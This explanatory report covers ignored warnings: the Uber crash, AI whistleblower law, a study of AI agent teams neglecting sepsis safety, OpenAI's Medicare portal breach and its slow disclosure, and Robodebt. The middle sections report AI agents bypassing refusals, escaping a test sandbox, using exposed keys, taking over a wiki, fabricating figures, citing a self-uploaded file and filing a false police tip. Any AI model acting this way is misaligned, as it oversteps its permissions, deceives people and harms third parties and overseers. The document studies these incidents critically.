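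Fear of false alarms also affected the car's software. When the system recognised an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second without alerting the operator, because Uber's engineers worried that the car would manoeuvre violently to avoid hazards that did not exist. In Tempe, the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the delay, the car could not have stopped in time within the braking limits Uber had set, but braking earlier could have reduced its speed at impact, which was 39 miles per hour. Uber later removed the delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

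After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department, put a second operator back in each car and introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee raise a problem and ask for testing to be suspended. This is close to what Miller had asked for. However, it does not let employees stop the tests themselves, and the NTSB's report does not show how managers responded to these requests.

ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reports that the NTSB put most weight on Uber's "inadequate safety culture" in explaining the death, but also cited the distracted operator, the pedestrian's impairment and weak oversight by Arizona. The criminal case, however, ended five years later with the operator pleading guilty to endangerment, according to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025).

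### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Miller could write to his bosses freely, but some employees leaving OpenAI faced a contract that restricted what they could say for the rest of their lives. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the clauses or take back their shares.

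In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to commit to supporting open criticism and not enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks. It also asked them to commit to setting up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to not retaliating against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

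The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other routes had failed and could then publish confidential information. The letter allowed companies to protect trade secrets, but an employee who is wrong about a danger can still do damage by describing an unreleased system, and the company cannot take the information back.

Some of this has changed. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. People also now give public warnings when they resign. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, which spread widely online in September 2026.

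Employees who want to keep their jobs are in a weaker position. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is very hard to prove in such a case, and coworkers who see the dismissal may decide to keep quiet whatever the reason for it.

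### What whistleblower laws cover

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. That works well in banking or aviation, where detailed rules make most dangerous conduct illegal. AI has far fewer rules. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary protections didn't help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A tester who told a regulator in April 2025 that the new GPT-4o flattered users would have struggled to name a law OpenAI was breaking.

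Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting people who report danger as well as those who report illegal conduct, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal. California has mostly taken the first approach and the European Union the second.

| | Who has protection | What the report must concern | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
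| EU, Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US federal, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Pending in Congress |

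California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing covered employees for raising concerns or using contracts to silence them. Employees can take a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. The monthly update is useful because a manager who has to write one cannot simply leave a report unanswered.

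The law defines danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The OpenAI reviewers who were worried about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would probably not have qualified, since such an attack would be unlikely to reach 50 victims. The Canadian police are also not on the list of recipients. An ongoing harm, such as a chatbot slightly worsening many users' delusions, does not meet the single-incident requirement. An engineer who happens to notice a danger outside their own job may not be a covered employee.

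The European rules protect more people. Firms with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may go straight to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The report has to concern a breach, but the directive's definition includes technically lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks a company is ignoring such a risk can therefore often describe it as a breach, though this argument has not been tested in court.

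The federal bill comes closest to protecting reports about lawful but dangerous conduct. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November.

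If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a separate House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Unless those rules protect staff, employees in California could end up with less protection than they have now.

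The 50-casualty threshold in SB 53's danger test seems much too high for reports to a regulator, since a mistaken report does fairly little harm. A high threshold makes more sense for going to the press. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test narrow, because employees at AI companies disagree sharply about which systems are dangerous, and a law that protected every sincere worry would make it hard to remove someone who disrupts the work with weak claims. But SB 53 already limits that problem by protecting only reports to officials and to people inside the company.

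Legal protection can only reduce the fear of reprisal. It does little for someone who thinks a colleague has already reported the problem, or who softens bad news out of embarrassment.

### Silence in teams of AI agents

AI developers increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, which can fail to act on a danger in much the same way. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found on 12 tasks that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically or safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) then investigated why.

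In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

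(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points with the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

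The transcripts suggest that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the sepsis gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem if they did notice. Some said that another agent should deal with it, and some argued that it didn't need fixing. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender, and the 16% was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so even the 84% does not prove cause.

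Srinivasan and colleagues also tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. Another was a safety document, a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives the improvement over the ordinary team, averaged across all five models, in percentage points of the safety score.

| Set-up | Sepsis | News recommender |
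|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |

A safety lead alone closed the average gap on the sepsis task but had almost no effect on the recommender task. Using the lead and the document together worked most reliably. On a third type of task, writing consulting proposals, only Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, and an independent ethics lead brought that model above the level of a single agent.

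The remedies that failed on the sepsis task are just as relevant to escalation. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. A rule requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the project manager also failed. That rule can only work after somebody notices a problem, and the agents in these teams often never ran the finished system. The safety lead had a reason to run it and the power to fix the problems it found.

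The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks force a conflict between safety and business that many real projects don't have. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is easy to accept when the alternative is missing fatal infections but more debatable for the news recommender. Unlike employees, the agents cannot lose their jobs, and their failure to act may partly copy habits in the human writing they learned from. Still, the sepsis result suggests that dividing up work can be enough to leave a danger unattended, even when nobody has anything to fear from reporting it.

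## The Medicare portal breach and its slow route to the government

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI research agent looking for public figures on medicine spending bypassed a refusal and read non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September.

Accounts of neglected warnings rarely show how long each person had the warning. This account can, because Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Most of the dates below come from the timeline of these messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

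### Where 92 days went

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
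| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that it is | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber bodies know | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

The breach went undetected for 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before telling anyone in Australia, and the news took another 9 days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. Detection therefore took up nearly three-fifths of the 92 days, the company almost a third and the government a tenth. The first two figures could be slightly off, because OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but someone there may have spotted it earlier.

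OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the breach, although the widely quoted figure is 84, which mixes US and Australian dates. The agent entered the portal on 18 June US time, the date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and other reports. It was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI sent the email on 9 September Californian time, which was 10 September in Australia. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, but using either country's dates throughout gives 83.

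Public criticism has centred on the 29 days between discovery and disclosure. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* calls this gap the most significant delay. That is a fair judgement about blame, since people at OpenAI knew about the breach throughout. But the period before discovery was nearly twice as long, and faster disclosure would not have shortened it.

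### Why nobody noticed for 54 days

OpenAI, which had records of what its agent did, and Services Australia, which ran the portal, could each have caught the breach in June, but neither noticed it. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

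The agent was an experimental model for internal use, without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company as explaining that it gives its models research questions on many subjects to train them to find and interpret published information. Visiting a government statistics site was therefore what the agent was supposed to do, and only some of its actions there were improper. The record of those actions was a credible signal from the first morning, because any engineer who read it would have wanted to investigate. Nobody read it until OpenAI had a reason to review its old runs.

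That reason was the Hugging Face incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI code. OpenAI then began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs to see which other organisations its agents had affected. If the review began around that date, nobody was looking for the first 32 days, and the review took about another 22 days to find the Medicare breach.

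OpenAI's review searched billions of runs for very rare events, and by October the company had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. If those incidents came from, say, 1,000 runs out of a billion, then one run in a million was a problem. Attack planning among chatbot users is similarly rare, but it is harder to detect because a conversation doesn't show whether a user means what he types. Logs record whether an agent got past a refusal on somebody else's server, so a detector that works from them can be right much more often.

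Searching afterwards is also expensive. Around the end of September, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, which used its models to search about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 dedicated processors. Checking runs as they happen need not cost more, since a computer has to read the same data either way. It could also have reduced the 54 days to hours. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and added controls to block live internet access.

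### Why OpenAI waited another 29 days

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations. The review had found activity on several Australian government sites, and on some of them it was hard to tell whether the agents had done anything wrong. If a company reports a breach of a foreign government's health system and then has to withdraw the report, it has wasted people's time and perhaps alarmed the public needlessly.

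Waiting for all the facts was a problem because OpenAI didn't have access to some of them. Only Services Australia could say which of the files were sensitive, or check its own server's records against OpenAI's. OpenAI also lacked information about a Victorian health reporting system, from which its agents had taken configuration details and survey statistics. It conceded that it was unclear how much of this material should have been accessible, because that depended on the Victorian agency's own policies.

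The extra weeks did not produce an accurate notice either. OpenAI's security team wrote in the 10 September email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys. But the company's public statement of 28 September, which Gibson reproduces, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have discovered this in between, or the word may have meant different things in the two documents. The difference matters because the agency would need to change any stolen credentials immediately.

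In its public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its response as well as for the breach. According to TechRadar, OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the Australian agencies updated as it learned more. Kwon said more generally that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He said the company now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly.

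### The choice of inbox

OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. The agency checks this inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

The wording of OpenAI's message suited the address it went to. Staff wrote that they were reporting a "security vulnerability", recommended that the responsible team investigate it, offered a briefing and signed off with "Best". Independent security researchers routinely send messages like this. When they find a security flaw in a website, they typically test it gently, perhaps leave a harmless file as proof, and write to whatever contact address the owner has published.

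OpenAI's security team probably followed this custom because it was the closest thing they had to a procedure. But researchers use it to report security holes that somebody could exploit, whereas OpenAI was reporting that its own system had already exploited one to get into a government server. The email did disclose that the model had read files and created a small test file, but a busy reader could easily have taken this for a researcher's proof that the hole existed.

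The label probably affected what happened next. Staff who receive a vulnerability report first ask whether the hole is real, whereas staff who are told of an intrusion ask what the intruder took and who else needs to know, and asking who else needs to know gets the news to ministers much faster. Kwon accepted part of this criticism when he said OpenAI should use "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government hear about an incident.

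### Nine days inside the government

The email reached Services Australia early on a Thursday morning. Staff found it 35 and a half hours later, on Friday afternoon, during what the agency calls a daily sweep of the inbox. No email should wait that long if the inbox is checked daily, so Thursday's sweep presumably missed it or didn't happen.

The team began sorting the report on Friday but didn't start checking the weakness until Monday. That day Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked on it overnight, and on Tuesday the team confirmed the weakness with help from penetration testers, who attack a system for its owner to find flaws. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute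 did not all know until Saturday, four days later.

This was reasonable treatment for a report from the public. An agency that invites tip-offs from anyone has to check them before it alerts ministers, and the team began strengthening the portal's defences while it was still investigating. Strictly speaking, these nine days were not an escalation failure, because the report reached people who could act on it and did.

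However, the agency should have given more weight to the sender's identity. A company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own product, so OpenAI's email was far more believable than an average tip. The agency could have made it a rule to forward any such admission by an AI developer to the national cyber bodies on the day it was read, marked as unconfirmed. That would have saved about eight of the nine days, and a phone call from OpenAI to the right office could have saved nearly all of them.

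However, telling more offices about an incident sooner makes it more likely to leak while the weakness is still open. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to do so.

### What the government's review has found

The government set up a taskforce to review the incident urgently and decide whether its existing procedures suit incidents involving AI. It also began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. It is considering whether the breach broke Australian law.

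Early findings suggested that the damage was limited. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the main Medicare system was not compromised and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was separate from the main system and mostly served researchers who wanted aggregate figures. It was also old, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected platform.

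Marles was too reassuring about three other agencies whose websites the agents had visited. He said those visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried and failed to get past access controls in connection with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and had used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health system. A model had also obtained operational logs and configuration details from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau through a public tool. OpenAI later added a fifth site, a state database of past fires, where a model had worked out technical details that the service was not meant to reveal. None of this seems to have hurt anyone, but a few more days of checking might have prevented the errors in the ministers' first account.

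The investigation is also meant to explain why no government system detected the intrusion. That may be its most useful contribution, because Australia cannot rely on every intruder to report the breach. Kwon reasonably told the hearing that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, since criminals could do on purpose what OpenAI's agent did by accident.

The case has also given the Labor government more reason to introduce the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027. The government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome.

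### OpenAI's framework for publishing misalignment

On 16 September, while staff at Services Australia were still passing the news along internally, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which includes a procedure for telling the public about cases like this. The framework covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, defined broadly as behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

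An earlier decision to stay quiet had led to the framework. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. OpenAI then promised to write criteria for unauthorised activity less serious than a security breach. CNA adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

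Any employee can now flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
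| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may require notice to third parties or a wider safety review | No fixed date |

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, which is particularly for cases involving third parties. The Medicare breach would presumably have gone there too. The framework therefore sets deadlines for cases that mostly concern OpenAI itself, but none for cases where a third party may need to fix a vulnerability.

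An early public report could lead criminals to a weakness that the owner hasn't fixed, which is a good reason to delay publishing such cases but not to delay telling the owner. If OpenAI had applied even its 12-day target to a private notice, counting from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 28 August, 13 days before it did. Under the six-day target, it would have heard by 20 August. Kwon later promised immediate notice, which fills this gap, but a promise made at a hearing is easier to forget than a deadline in a written procedure.

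OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model used access keys it had found online to try to look up a company's earnings, failed, and then presented made-up figures as real. In another, a model uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for five weeks. OpenAI did say that the six were not a full account of known cases and don't indicate how often misalignment happens.

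The framework is still an improvement. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" and that it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. One of the six cases dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the framework came out. The target dates will at least let outsiders ask why a simple case took longer than 12 days, provided OpenAI also publishes the date an employee flagged it.

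### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has also found intrusions by its models by going back over old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic published this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and urged other developers to search their own records. It wrote that the post gave its current understanding and that it would correct any details that changed. This is roughly what OpenAI later said it should have done for Australia.

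At the Sydney hearing on 6 October, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. He said the company would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find any misaligned activity.

Three days later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

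In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the tip had been marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Those two months include the time before Anthropic noticed, so they should be compared with OpenAI's 83 days, not its 29. Anthropic was faster, but not by enough to suggest that it had solved the problem of detection.

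The Philadelphia case also shows a kind of harm that can grow with delay. An agent that reads statistics does most of its damage at once, but a false tip in a murder inquiry can waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion for as long as the police believe it, and they may have no way of knowing that a machine made it up. The spam label probably prevented such harm in this case.

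### Early notice or complete notice

Kwon's rule that partial information is better than none has drawbacks, though it sounds obvious after the Medicare case. A reviewer going through billions of runs will find a lot of activity that looks like an intrusion but isn't. If OpenAI reported all of it immediately, agencies would spend their time checking reports that OpenAI could have ruled out itself. First accounts are also often wrong, as Marles's was about the other websites.

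The harm from waiting is less visible, because it falls on someone who doesn't know there is a problem. During the 29 days, anyone else who found the hole in the Medicare portal could have used it. Server records that would help an investigation can also expire, since many organisations keep them for only a few months.

Some invented figures help to weigh these against each other. Suppose a mistaken notice costs the recipient $5,000 in staff time. Suppose also that a criminal who found the hole would do $5 million of damage, and that the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 for each day the hole stays open. The expected cost of waiting 29 days is then

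29 × (1/10,000) × $5,000,000 = $14,500.

If waiting would prevent every mistaken notice, then by the cost rule for alarms, immediate notice is better when the probability that a suspected breach is real is above 5,000 / (5,000 + 14,500), or about 26%. For a portal that holds only aggregate statistics, $500,000 of damage may be more realistic, which would raise the threshold to about 78%. OpenAI was probably more than 78% sure by 12 August, since its security team had already written up the incident.

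On the same figures, three days of checking costs only $1,500 for the more sensitive system and $150 for the statistics portal. A short check is therefore easy to justify if it removes many of the mistakes, but four weeks of checking is much harder to justify, particularly when the recipient has some of the missing facts.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by sending more than one message. In the first, it can state what it knows, what it doesn't know and when it will write again. It can then follow up with a corrected account. This costs the company very little. If each affected organisation took up two days of a staff member's time, at $1,000 a day, 100 organisations would cost $200,000, which is less than half of what OpenAI was spending on its review each day. The burden is greater for the recipient, because a small agency may have to act on a first message that later turns out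 to be wrong. But the agency can start with easy precautions, such as saving its records and changing passwords, and leave the more demanding ones until the company confirms the details.

Legal risk can discourage companies from reporting breaches promptly. Australia might never have known about this breach without OpenAI's email, which has since led to calls for legal action against the company. There is no public evidence that fear of liability caused the 29-day delay. But if Australia punishes OpenAI for the breach itself, the next company's lawyers will have a stronger reason to ask for more facts before anyone writes to a government. A penalty for late notice would avoid that problem, though if the deadline is counted from when a company discovers a breach, the company has less reason to look for one.

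## Why governments leave warnings unanswered

OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from an inbox at Services Australia to the prime minister's office. From 2015 to 2019 the same agency, called the Department of Human Services for most of that time, ran an automated debt-collection scheme called Robodebt. Government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that its method might not comply with the law, but the government took almost five years to abandon it.

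Officials had the advice throughout this long delay, so slow channels cannot explain it. Researchers who study ignored warnings have mostly looked for the explanation in what the people in charge would lose by acting.

### Predictable surprises

In their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*, Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, management researchers at Harvard Business School, use the term for events that surprise an organisation even though its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee them. Two of their main examples are weak airline security before the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it.

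In their account, leaders usually know that the problem exists and is getting worse. Fixing it means spending money or losing support immediately, while the benefit is preventing harm that might have come years later, which nobody notices. A small group that gains from inaction, such as airlines that would have had to pay for better screening, lobbies hard and disputes the evidence.

Short terms of office add to the problem. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 100. The government pays the cost whether or not harm is coming, so the public gains if the probability of harm is above 1/100, or 1%. Now suppose the harm, if it comes, is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, and the minister expects to stay for two. A minister who counts only the harm that would arrive during those two years will wait until the probability is above

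1 / (100 × 0.2) = 5%.

The theory rests on cases that Bazerman and Watkins chose because the disaster happened, and it does not fit the swine flu alarm of 1976 well. After an outbreak at an army base killed a soldier, American health officials warned of a possible pandemic, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 45 million people got the vaccine, but no pandemic came. Health authorities linked the vaccine to about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. The head of the federal disease-control agency lost his job. Officials who remember such a case have a good reason to hesitate before acting on a warning.

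### Judging the person who warns

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, studies people whose warnings the authorities ignored and who turned out to be right. One was Harry Markopolos, who told the US financial regulator for years that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, had himself warned about al-Qaeda before 2001.

Clarke and Eddy used these cases to draw up a checklist covering the warning, the decision makers, the warner and the critics. Two of its items are whether anything like the event has happened before, since people tend to dismiss the unprecedented, and whether anyone is clearly responsible for the problem. A warner deserves more attention if they are a proven expert who works from data. Critics deserve less if they have a professional stake in the old view, or if they accept the substance of the warning but say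 that now is not the time to act.

The checklist is better for spotting bad reasons to dismiss a warner than for identifying who is right. All its traits come from people who turned out to be correct, and mistaken warners may share them. If 90% of correct warners were experts with data, but so were 60% of mistaken ones, that trait would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and would raise the probability that a warning is right from 2% to about 3%.

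The second half of the book is a fairer test, because it applies the checklist to warnings whose outcomes were unknown in 2017. One was about a pandemic, which arrived three years later. Another was Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning about advanced AI.

### Warnings of war

Research on preventing wars focuses more on what a warning would require its recipient to do. Alexander George and Jane Holl argued in a 1997 paper for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict that policymakers may resist a warning because taking it seriously would mean making a decision they don't want to make.

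In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had been ordered to register the Tutsi living in Kigali. The informant suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to raid a weapons store within 36 hours. UN headquarters, which had recently seen peacekeepers and American soldiers die in Somalia, refused permission and told him to inform Rwanda's president, whose party was training the militia. The genocide that began in April killed perhaps 800,000 people. Headquarters had received the warning and answered it quickly, so the main failure was its decision, although officials also did not take the cable to the Security Council.

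In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto think this literature is too quick to blame leaders' lack of political will. They treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which can fail because the recipient doesn't trust the source or because the source doesn't ask for anything specific. Their cases include Rwanda and Darfur, so they too rely heavily on wars that did break out.

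### How Robodebt produced debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported, the department asked for proof, and without proof it demanded money back.

A hypothetical student earns $26,000 in half a year of full-time work, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She reports all this correctly. The scheme spreads her income evenly across the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. She might need payslips from years earlier to clear herself, because the department went back as far as 2010.

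By late 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement for the victims and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) puts the number of people higher, at about 526,000, with 794,000 debts. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

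### Five years of warnings

The commission could compel witnesses and obtain emails written at the time, so it could establish who held each warning. The table follows an official summary of its findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Human Services ran the scheme, and a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law behind it.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
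|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaged debts may not be consistent with the law | Social Services objects in January 2015, and Human Services removes the mention of averaging from its draft |
| 2014 | Human Services' own analysis finds that over 95% of averaged debts differ from manually calculated ones | Work on the proposal speeds up |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raises concerns with her managers and then emails the head of the department | The head does not engage with them |
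| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is not enough evidence for a debt | Human Services neither appeals nor changes the scheme |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, criticises the scheme's legality at a conference | A summary reaches the head of Human Services that evening, and nothing follows |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sends Social Services unfavourable draft advice | Social Services pays the invoice and never has the advice finalised |
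| March 2019 | The government's solicitors advise that a woman suing over her debt has good prospects | Human Services takes five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that the averaging is unlawful | The minister learns of it after 35 days and Social Services after 44 |

The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

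### Why the warnings changed nothing

Stopping would have had an immediate cost, because the government had budgeted for the savings of about $1 billion that the proposal promised from nearly 867,000 reviews. The harm was nearly constant and spread over hundreds of thousands of people with little influence. Most of them could not tell whether their own debt was an isolated mistake.

Splitting responsibility between two departments allowed the legal objection to get lost before it reached Cabinet. The paper that ministers approved in March 2015 omitted income averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. Social Services knew the law, but some of its officials said it did not know that Human Services still planned to use averaging.

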